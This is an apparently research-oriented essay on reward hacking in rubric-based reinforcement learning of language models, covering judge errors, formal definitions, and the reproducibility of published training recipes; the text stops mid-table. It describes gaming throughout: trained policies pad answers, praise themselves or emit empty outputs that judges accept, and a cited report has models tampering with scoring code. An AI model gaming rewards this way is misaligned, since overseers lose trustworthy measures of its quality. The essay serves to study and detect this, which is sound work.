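# Building a reproducible testbed for reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning

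## Rubric rewards and how a model is trained on them

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing a report. The model in training (the policy) answers a question. A second language model, the training judge, compares the answer with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria usually specific to that question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the weights of the met criteria add up to a score. An update to the policy then makes high-scoring answers more likely. After a few hundred updates, the scores have usually risen well above where they began.

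A policy's scores can rise because its answers have improved or because it has picked up habits that the judge rewards by mistake, which researchers call reward hacking. A testbed for reward hacking is a set of training runs built so that an experimenter can tell which happened.

### Why some tasks need a rubric

In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the final number with the known solution or running the code against a suite of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and much of the recent progress in reasoning models came from it. Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned scorer, so developers can train for longer before something goes wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a developer may also want to reward style, consistency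 or length, but an answer key doesn't determine how much to reward each one.

One question in a medical training set asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (dangerously acidic blood). The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast causes complications. A program could check whether an answer contains "150", but not whether it explains why the dose is so far below the formula's or whether it also contains something dangerous.

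The older approach to such tasks is a reward model, a network trained on human choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a single score. It works in any domain where people can compare two answers. But it needs a great many comparisons, it tends to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and its score comes without an explanation.

The bicarbonate question comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Scale AI paper whose recipe most later experiments follow. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the use of explicit written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied one fixed list of principles to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues instead gave each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts its own rubric and used the resulting score directly as the reward.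 Fixed generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse in their comparison because they miss what a particular question requires.

Language models also wrote these rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. They worked from a reference answer and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall (a likely mistake). On HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, policies trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics were written with a reference answer and 32.0% when they were not. Policies trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%.

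Large developers now use rubric rewards alongside rule-based checks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and, for general tasks, a judge model with a separate rubric for each prompt. Rubrics can also help when an answer key exists, because a correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that uses them to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions.

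### From verdicts to a reward

The judge receives the prompt, the answer and the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, print the full instructions they gave their judges. In one call, the judge returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion in the rubric. If a criterion has several parts, all of them must hold, except that one example is enough for lists that begin with "such as" or "including". Some criteria describe a fault, for instance "is overly verbose", and carry a negative weight. The judge must still report whether the description fits, so an answer without the fault gets "not met".

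Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ for the verdict, 1 if met and 0 if not. The reward is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer receives the weight of each desired quality it has and each fault it avoids. Dividing the sum by the rubric's total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a checkable maths problem is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

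The signs of the weights need care in any reproduction. Gunjal and colleagues print a simpler formula, $\sum w_k g_k / \sum w_k$, which works only if all the weights are positive. Their training runs met this condition because the four labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, with pitfalls phrased as virtues ("the response avoids misinformation"). However, the example rubrics in the paper's appendix give pitfalls a weight of −1. With the bicarbonate rubric, the simpler formula gives a perfect answer 22/21, slightly more than full marks. The pitfalls are also worded inconsistently. The one in the medical example describes a fault, while the one in the science example describes a virtue but still has a negative weight, so a literal reading would penalise good answers.

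HealthBench uses another scoring rule, which subtracts points for faults but counts only positive points in the denominator. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model both ways and got 0.212 with HealthBench's rule and 0.474 with the formula above. The choice of rule hardly changes the ranking of their checkpoints, but comparing absolute scores from different papers is not very informative without knowing which rule each paper used.

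*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents to write research reports and has the judge grade each criterion from 0 to 4 instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. The rubric supplies half of the final reward, and the rest comes from format, citations and use of the search tool.

All of these are forms of explicit aggregation, in which the judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the weights, and gives the answer one overall rating, say from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results with implicit aggregation and found fixed weighted sums somewhat brittle. I still expect explicit aggregation to be better for a testbed, because it records every criterion the judge gave credit for.

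### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that usually turns rewards into updates. Each step begins with a prompt, to which the policy writes several answers, called rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt, as did Mahmoud and colleagues. The policy receives only the prompt, while the judge also receives the rubric and gives each rollout a reward.

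GRPO then compares the rollouts with one another. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. A reward of 0.6 has no fixed meaning here: it counts as good in a weak group and as bad in a strong one. If all the rollouts score the same, the rubric gives the policy nothing to learn from that prompt.

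Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result, as *FIPO* (2026) stresses. The update raises the probability of each token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. In full, the policy maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

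Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 based on a single batch.

The last term is the KL penalty. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the policy before training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and 0.01 in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues. DeepSeek's engineers later found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. The penalty restrains all movement away from the reference model, so it slows a policy's progress in learning medicine as well as in learning to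 game the judge.

### A worked example

Suppose that the bicarbonate question has a rubric of three criteria, adapted from the published one:

1. Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours (weight 5).
2. Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid the complications of correcting too fast (weight 4).
3. Recommends giving the full 780 mEq at once (weight −1).

The policy writes four answers. A gives the right dose and the full explanation. B gives the right dose and says it is only a partial correction, but doesn't explain why. C gives only the right dose. D recommends 780 mEq.

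A careful judge and a careless judge differ only on whether B meets the second criterion. The careful judge does not give B credit because half of what the criterion requires is missing, while the careless judge gives credit because B contains the words "partial correction".

| Answer | Reward, careful judge | Advantage | Reward, careless judge | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | +1.26 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
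| B | 0.6 | +0.14 | 1.0 | +0.86 |
| C | 0.6 | +0.14 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.54 | 0.0 | −1.59 |

Under the careless judge, the update reinforces B exactly as much as A, because the reward is the same for an explanation and for a phrase that resembles one. The mistake also reduces A's advantage by about a third and changes C's from slightly positive to slightly negative, although C is as good as B by the rubric. If the judge keeps making this mistake, training will reward the policy for mentioning partial correction and give it little incentive to explain it.

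Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small judging error. Suppose four equally good answers should each score 0.6, but the judge wrongly credits one of them with a criterion worth a tenth of the total weight. The rewards are then 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first answer gets an advantage of 1.73, more than A received above without any judging error. DeepSeek-V3.2 defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's mean, which here would be 0.075. The choice between the two versions of GRPO therefore affects how strongly a run responds to minor errors by the judge.

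Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often judges make such errors by comparing their verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and popular judge, gave undeserved credit in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers and 19.8% on scientific ones. The larger GPT-OSS-120B did so in 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively. In their training runs, the most common type of undeserved credit was for meeting only one part of a two-part criterion, even though the instructions explicitly forbade this. Better judges still make mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a best balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on met and unmet criteria) of 94.7% for research reports and 89.4% for coding agents.

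When these errors are random, they add noise but don't push the policy in a consistent direction. They are dangerous when they track a recognisable feature of the text, because the policy can then learn to produce that feature in every answer.

### Did the answers get better?

The reward curve of a training run cannot settle this, because the rewards come from the same judge that the policy is learning to satisfy. A separate benchmark helps only if its grading is also separate. Gunjal and colleagues reported that their best rubric-trained policy beat one trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench. The test used physicians' rubrics that were independent of the training rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test.

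The science policy was tested more strictly, on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions, which have known correct answers, and it gained up to 7%. The two figures come from different policies and different subjects, so the difference between them doesn't measure gaming. The 7% is good evidence that training on rubrics can produce real improvement. A testbed has to be able to answer questions such as how much of the 31% gain came from better medical advice and how much from a better fit to GPT-4o-mini's grading tendencies.

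## What it means to game a rubric reward

Measuring how much of a higher score comes from gaming requires a definition of gaming. Researchers use several definitions, and the same training run can count as reward hacking under one but not another.

In everyday use, "reward hacking" means cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term in this sense for models that tamper with the code that scores them. METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a plan to do this followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

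None of the definitions below requires the policy to know or intend anything. GRPO reinforces whatever appears in rollouts that score above average, so a habit can spread because it happened to score well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures than to comparable answers that didn't, and the trained models began to mention goblins.

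### Can the proxy mislead?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It applies to a pair of reward functions, the proxy and the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

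where $J$ is the reward a policy earns on average. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward form an unhackable pair. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although the house ends up dirtier. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single item that remains. Few rubrics are likely to meet this condition, because an answer can go wrong in many ways that no criterion mentions.

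The condition is even harder to meet when policies can vary their answers. Take the bicarbonate question again, and treat the careful judge's scores as the truth. The careless judge never reverses the true order of any two of the four answers. Its ranking differs only in that it scores A and B the same and puts B above C. But a policy that always gives answer B earns 1.0 from the careless judge and 0.6 from the careful one, while a policy that alternates between A and C earns 0.8 from both. The judges therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, which makes the pair of judges hackable.

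Skalse and colleagues proved that pairs of rewards are generally hackable. Across all policies that can choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. But a useful unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected form of that condition.

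Training can shift a language model's probabilities by any small amount, so nearly every rubric reward is hackable before the first update. An experimenter therefore can't use the definition alone to tell whether a particular run went wrong. But the experimenter can apply it to the run's saved checkpoints, which are a finite set, and check whether the training judge and a trusted measure actually rank any two of them in opposite orders.

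Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse's standard too strict and instead define reward hacking as an event. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that were poor from the start. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which sped up highway traffic but left the drivers behind them waiting indefinitely.

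### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a formula for the judge's score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, for instance towards long answers, flattery or an assurance that the answer is correct. Hacking occurs when, over training time $t$,

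$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \le 0$$

The average credit from bias grows while average quality stays flat or falls. The noise term plays no part.

In an ordinary run, nobody can observe the terms of this formula separately. The same paper therefore introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which the experimenters add their own bias to the reward. A second judge checks whether the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and if so, the reward goes up by a fixed bonus. The score before the bonus, called the clean reward, stands in for true quality.

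Wang and colleagues are right to be cautious and call the clean reward an "operational reference", because it comes from an ordinary judge with its own biases. In the formula, it is still $r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$, without the added bonus. The clean reward could stay flat while quality falls if the policy is also learning to exploit a flaw that nobody planted.

### Two definitions built for measurement

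In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. Every 20 steps, they test the policy on a benchmark outside its training data. Both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge from another developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. If the policy is catering to the training judge, the gap between the two scores widens.

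In their medical run, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. Late in the run, the policy scored about 98% on the training rubrics themselves.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measure exploitation by counting individual outputs. Their policy solves maths problems, and the judge only compares each answer with a reference answer, which amounts to a rubric with one criterion. A rule-based checker, hidden from the policy, also grades the answer. An output counts as exploitation if the judge accepts it, the checker marks it wrong, and it belongs to one of 14 known types of empty answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

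Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 test problems twice. Lyu and colleagues record an event when the share of these outputs that use one type of shortcut is at least five percentage points above its step 0 level in two consecutive tests. This method doesn't require judging quality, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers and shortcuts already on the list. A wrong answer that contains real mathematical work never counts, even if the judge accepts it.

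### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

Wang and colleagues' bias term has to hold everything systematic that separates the score from true quality. It's useful to split it in two. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality and let $S$ be the score that a faultless judge would give it under the same rubric. The training judge's score $J$ is then

$$J = q + (S - q) + (J - S)$$

$J$ can rise for three reasons, and all three can occur in one run. If $q$ has risen, the answers have improved. If $J - S$ has grown, the judge is giving more credit for criteria that the answers don't meet. If $S - q$ has grown, the answers meet the criteria, but the rubric leaves out something that matters.

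Answer B in the bicarbonate example is a case of judge error, with $J - S$ at 0.4 under the careless judge. A hypothetical answer E gives the right dose and the full explanation, then adds two pages of generic advice and an invented drug interaction. Both judges correctly give E full marks, because no criterion mentions padding or false warnings. But E is a worse answer than A. A stronger judge would fix the error in B's score, but fixing E's score requires a better rubric.

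Mahmoud and colleagues measure the two problems separately. They isolate judge error by keeping the rubric and replacing the training judge with stronger ones. To find what the rubric misses, they ask strong judges to compare answers both with and without seeing it. Even when the policy was trained on medical questions with their better training judge, the strong judges usually preferred it to the base model when they had the rubric, but usually preferred the base model when they didn't.

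The gap that Yang and colleagues track measures only judge error, because both of their judges apply the same criteria. If a policy met the criteria of an incomplete rubric exactly as written, both scores would rise together.

Vague criteria make it harder to tell a faulty rubric from a faulty training judge. Yang and colleagues describe a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", whatever the content. If the reference judge accepts the summary as good organisation, the problem is in the rubric; otherwise it is in the training judge. Changing the reference judge can therefore change how the same behaviour is classified, though precise criteria make this less likely.

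### Hard cases

The definitions disagree most about runs that don't end in obvious failure. The table shows the result under each definition for four such cases. The entries for Skalse and colleagues describe the pair of rewards, because their definition doesn't classify runs.

| Case | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
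| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality and self-praise rise together | Hackable | No | No | Yes, if the gap widens | Only for empty, wrong answers |
| The judge adds the same bias to every answer | Unhackable | No | No | No | No |
| Answers get longer, and some readers prefer this | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on whether length is quality or bias | Depends on the stronger judge | No |
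| A shortcut is present before training and doesn't grow | Hackable | No | No | No | No |

Suppose the clean reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 during a run, while the share of self-praising answers rises from 10% to 70%. With a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise, the value in CHERRL's main experiments, the average proxy reward rises from 0.55 to 0.95. Three quarters of that increase comes from the bonus. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, this isn't hacking, because the clean reward also rose. Their practical rule for dating the start of hacking could still flag this run, because it uses only the gap between the two rewards and how common the shortcut (here, self-praise) is among high-scoring answers.

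For such a run, it's more informative to report both how much the answers improved and how much gaming occurred than to give a yes-or-no verdict. The amount of gaming is the part of the proxy's rise that better answers don't account for.

Gaming can also reduce how much a policy improves. In one CHERRL run with a bonus for particular words, the HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 44.4, compared with 47.4 in a run without the bonus. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold would not detect this loss because the policy still beat its starting point. A testbed therefore needs a control run without the added bias as well as a measurement of the base policy.

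If a judge adds the same bonus to every answer, the ranking doesn't change, and GRPO removes the bonus when it subtracts the group's mean. Yang and colleagues use a similar point to argue that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove a divergence between the two curves. This holds only for a bias that adds the same number of points each time, not for a judge with fixed error rates.

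Suppose a judge accepts 20% of unmet criteria and rejects 5% of met ones. If a policy meets 30% of the criteria, its score is 42.5%, and if it meets 60%, its score is 65%. The gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 5 although the judge hasn't changed. But if a judge is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, its score can't rise while the share of met criteria falls. Curves that move in opposite directions are therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than the size of a gap. Yang and colleagues decline to interpret gap size, and they acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the policy changes, which the curves alone can't rule out.

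A judge that always gives extra credit for self-praise applies a constant rule, but a policy can exploit that rule because the credit depends on what the policy writes.

**Some readers prefer longer answers.** *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists a bias towards verbosity among the forms of reward hacking. Yang and colleagues' science run without any countermeasure provides a clear case. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. A moderately longer answer is harder to classify, because a student may welcome an explanation that a doctor in a hurry would skip. To apply any of the definitions that refer to true quality, somebody must first decide whose preference counts.

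A reference judge's own preferences implicitly determine how much length is acceptable. Some of the CHERRL policies that had learned a shortcut scored only slightly lower on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares pairs of answers. The experimenters suspect that this model favors the same patterns the policies had learned to exploit. It would be safer to decide before training how much length is acceptable, and to record length separately from quality.

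A shortcut present before training counts as hacking only to the extent that training increases it. Suppose the base policy praises itself in 30% of its answers, and the trained policy does so equally often. The judge overrates both, but training hasn't made this worse. Lyu and colleagues subtract the share at step 0 to exclude errors the judge was already making. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gap between the judges started at 29 points, and only its later widening to 44 counts as a sign of hacking.

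If self-praise instead grew to 60% while quality stayed flat, Wang and colleagues' definition would count it as reward hacking, regardless of where the habit came from. Lyu and colleagues' experiments also depend on distinguishing shortcuts present before reinforcement learning from growth during it, since they fine-tuned a small amount of each shortcut into their policies beforehand and then tracked which ones grew. An experimenter can make this distinction only by grading the base policy before the first update, with the same judges and shortcut detectors used afterward.

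## Reproducing a rubric-based training run

Reproducing a training run can mean three things. In an exact reproduction, every number comes out the same. In a statistical reproduction, another team trains with the same recipe and gets curves that differ from the published ones by no more than runs with different seeds differ from each other. (A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices.) In a conceptual reproduction, the conclusion still holds with a different policy, judge or set of prompts.

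Exact reproduction is realistic for the analysis but not for the training, because rerunning a team's code will almost certainly produce different rollouts. Anyone can still recompute the team's graphs exactly if it publishes every rollout and verdict rather than just its code.

A claim that policies game a particular judge under a particular recipe needs a statistical reproduction, because the gaming might have been an accident of one run. A claim about rubric rewards in general also needs a conceptual reproduction. Attempting only the conceptual one is risky, because a team that changes the policy, the judge and the prompts together and then sees no gaming can't tell which change was responsible or whether the original result was a fluke.

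Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges that don't see the rubric usually prefer the base model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partially reproduces this finding with a different policy, training judge and training setup. In medicine, its two rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they had a stable preference. In science, the figures were 1% and 90%, so the result there depends on the judge.

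### Four published recipes

The table compares the recipes of four teams that trained policies against rubric rewards. A dash marks a setting that the paper doesn't state.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Qwen3, 4B and 8B |
| Training judge | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4o-mini | Doubao-mini |
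| Prompts per step | 128 (inferred) | — | 64 (inferred) | 64 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | — | 16 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | — | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | about 490 in medicine (inferred) | varies | 600 | 300 |
| KL coefficient | 0.01 | — | — | 0 |
| Length cap (tokens) | 2,000 | — | — | 8,192 |
| Runs per condition | one | one reported | one, with one exception | three |
| Compute | 16 H100s for 1.5 days per run | about 2,000 H100-hours in all | — | — |

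The inferred entries come from arithmetic. Mahmoud and colleagues put 8 prompts on each of 16 GPUs, which makes 128 per step. Five passes over their 12,519 medical prompts then take 489 steps, which fits their last evaluation at step 475. Yang and colleagues equate 600 steps with about 1.3 passes over their 29,418 science prompts, which gives 64 prompts per step.

The paper by Wang and colleagues leaves out settings needed to reproduce its run, so a reproducer would have to look for them in the code. The other recipes differ in nearly every row of the table. If two of these papers report different results on gaming, at least half a dozen differences between their recipes could explain it, even if the theory is right.

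### Prompts and rubrics

Three of the four teams used RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with machine-written rubrics, but each trained on a different set of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used 19,806 science prompts from the collection, while Yang and colleagues used 29,418. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* removes duplicates, keeps only rubrics with 5 to 60 criteria, and takes its science prompts from Gunjal and colleagues instead of RubricHub. A team therefore has to publish its list of prompts as well as the name of the collection.

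It also has to publish the rubrics, because some of them can be gamed. Yang and colleagues print one for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The answer is a range of a few years, but the rubric has 16 criteria. One requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another requires two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a brief answer. A policy can learn to meet the first two of these without learning any medicine.

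Test prompts can leak into such collections. RubricHub's science prompts come partly from ResearchQA, the benchmark Yang and colleagues used to test their science policies. They found that only 368 of ResearchQA's 703 validation prompts were absent from the training data, and they report results on those.

Wang and colleagues trained on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, which contains English instructions with constraints that a judge or program can verify. The choice of dataset affected which shortcuts appeared. A bonus for warm closing phrases led to gaming by about step 68 on HealthBench but never on VerInstruct, while a bonus for a rigid format led to gaming only on VerInstruct.

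HealthBench is an awkward choice for training because the other three teams use it as a test. A laboratory that trains on it should hold out some of the conversations so that it still has a medical benchmark the policy wasn't trained on.

### The judge and its instructions

A judge's size and reputation are poor guides to its errors. Among the judges Mahmoud and colleagues tested on medical answers, GPT-OSS-20B gave undeserved credit in 5.0% of its verdicts, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 37.1%. Two teams that both describe their judge as "a small open model" could therefore see very different amounts of gaming.

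The grading prompt is part of the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has its judge return only true or false, without the explanations that Mahmoud and colleagues request. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt also forbids credit for half-met criteria, and omitting that sentence would probably make the judge more lenient.

A team can grade the whole rubric in one call or grade each criterion in a separate call. Mahmoud and colleagues tried both on a medical sample, and the two methods' agreement with human experts differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. That's reassuring, but the answers came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these judges. In a single call, one confident sentence such as "this answer covers every requirement" could sway thirty verdicts at once. The check is worth repeating on answers from late in a run where the model has learned to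 game the rubric.

Cost usually determines whether the judge scores all criteria in one call or each in a separate call. At one call per rollout, five passes over 12,519 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt require about a million judge calls. Yang and colleagues count about 30 criteria per medical rubric, so separate calls would take about 30 million.

How the verdicts are turned into a reward matters more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores medical policies for appropriateness, using physicians' criteria that were not used in training. The untrained 4B model scored 54.1. Training with the usual weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, while training with the same criteria but a single overall rating from the judge lowered it only to 36.7. The phrase "weighted sum" is also ambiguous, since this paper's version follows HealthBench's scoring rule rather than Mahmoud and colleagues' formula.

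### Settings of the training algorithm

**Length cap.** In Mahmoud and colleagues' work, medical answers grew to about four times their original length under GPT-4o-mini. A tighter cap limits how much a policy can pad, but it doesn't necessarily prevent damage to answer quality. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* halved its limit to 4,096 tokens, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

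Its recipe also subtracts up to 0.5 from the reward of very long answers. A team that does this should log the judge's score and the final reward separately, because the length penalty can otherwise hide a rise in the judge's score.

**Rollouts per prompt.** More rollouts make a rare shortcut more likely to appear. If a policy produces a shortcut in 1% of its answers, a group of 8 contains at least one example with probability $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%, and a group of 16 does with probability 14.9%.

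Suppose that one rollout in a group of $G$ uses the shortcut and scores higher, while the rest tie. Its advantage is then $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for 8 rollouts and 3.87 for 16. GRPO averages over the group, so a shortcut with small probability $p$ receives an expected push of about

$$Gp \cdot \frac{\sqrt{G-1}}{G} = p\sqrt{G-1}$$

per prompt. Going from 8 to 16 rollouts raises this by 46%. Real groups rarely tie so neatly, but a team that halves the number of rollouts to save money should expect rare shortcuts to take hold later, if at all.

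**Learning rate and number of steps.** The usual optimisers change the weights at each step by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so about 490 steps at 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ can change a policy much more than 300 steps at 10⁻⁶.

A short run can end before gaming appears. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240, so a reproduction that stopped at step 200 would have shown only improvement. The self-praise that Wang and colleagues induced took hold at steps 460 and 478, so a 300-step run would have missed it both times.

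**KL penalty.** This setting can make gaming disappear for an uninteresting reason. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the following for medical policies trained on the weighted sum, where coverage is the score on HealthBench's own rubrics:

| KL coefficient | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
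| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

A KL coefficient of 0.04 removes most of the damage, but also two thirds of the gain in coverage. A team that copied this value from DeepSeekMath could report in good faith that its judge is hard to game when the policy had barely moved. The coefficient also doesn't transfer between recipes, since Mahmoud and colleagues saw plenty of gaming at 0.01 with a higher learning rate. The measured KL divergence at each checkpoint is more informative to report because it shows how far the policy moved.

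### How many seeds?

Mahmoud and colleagues trained once per configuration because they lacked the compute for more. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so the intervals show how much the score would vary with other prompts, but not with repeated training runs.

Yang and colleagues also trained once per configuration, with one exception. Their countermeasure, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. They trained the 4B medical policy twice with the version that drops half of the criteria. The stronger judge's average score late in training was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The countermeasure gained about three points or nothing depending on the run, which shows why training once per configuration is a problem.

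The paper's headline gain of "up to 3%" on HealthBench-Hard comes from the 26.2 run. When the paper compares this method with a refined version that drops similar criteria together, it uses the 23.1 run, and the refined version scores 2.8 points higher. With the earlier run of each, the refined version scores 1.1 points lower. Yang and colleagues disclose all four numbers. The effect goes in the same direction in most of their other settings, which is better evidence for dropout than any single result.

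*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained each main condition with three seeds. Its own method, ProRubric, gives credit for a group of related criteria only if all of them hold. Appropriateness scores were 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1 with the weighted sum and 39.8, 36.2 and 34.5 with ProRubric, an average gain of 10.8 points. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, ProRubric scored 3.5 and 5.6 points below the weighted sum with two seeds and 6.6 points above it with the third, so the result would have looked clear with any one seed alone.

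These spreads allow a rough calculation of what three seeds can show. The standard deviations across seeds were 2.2 and 2.7 points, so the difference between two three-run means has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.2^2}{3}+\frac{2.7^2}{3}} \approx 2.0$$

With so few runs, a difference has to be nearly three standard errors, or about six points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. Three seeds are therefore enough to detect the 10.8-point effect, but wouldn't be enough for a three-point effect with a similar spread.

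### When the judge changes or disappears

Three of the four recipes include a training judge that only its provider can run. Two use GPT-4o-mini and one uses Doubao-mini. Providers retire older models, and they can also change the model behind an unchanged name. After either change, a statistical reproduction is impossible, however well the run was documented. Mahmoud and colleagues give a dated version for the model that graded HealthBench, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. A dated version prevents silent substitution, but the provider can still withdraw the model.

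The cross-checks in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* give an idea of what happens when a team has to replace its evaluation judge. Three judges scored medical answers from the untrained 4B model and from policies trained on the weighted sum:

| Judge | Untrained | Trained | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
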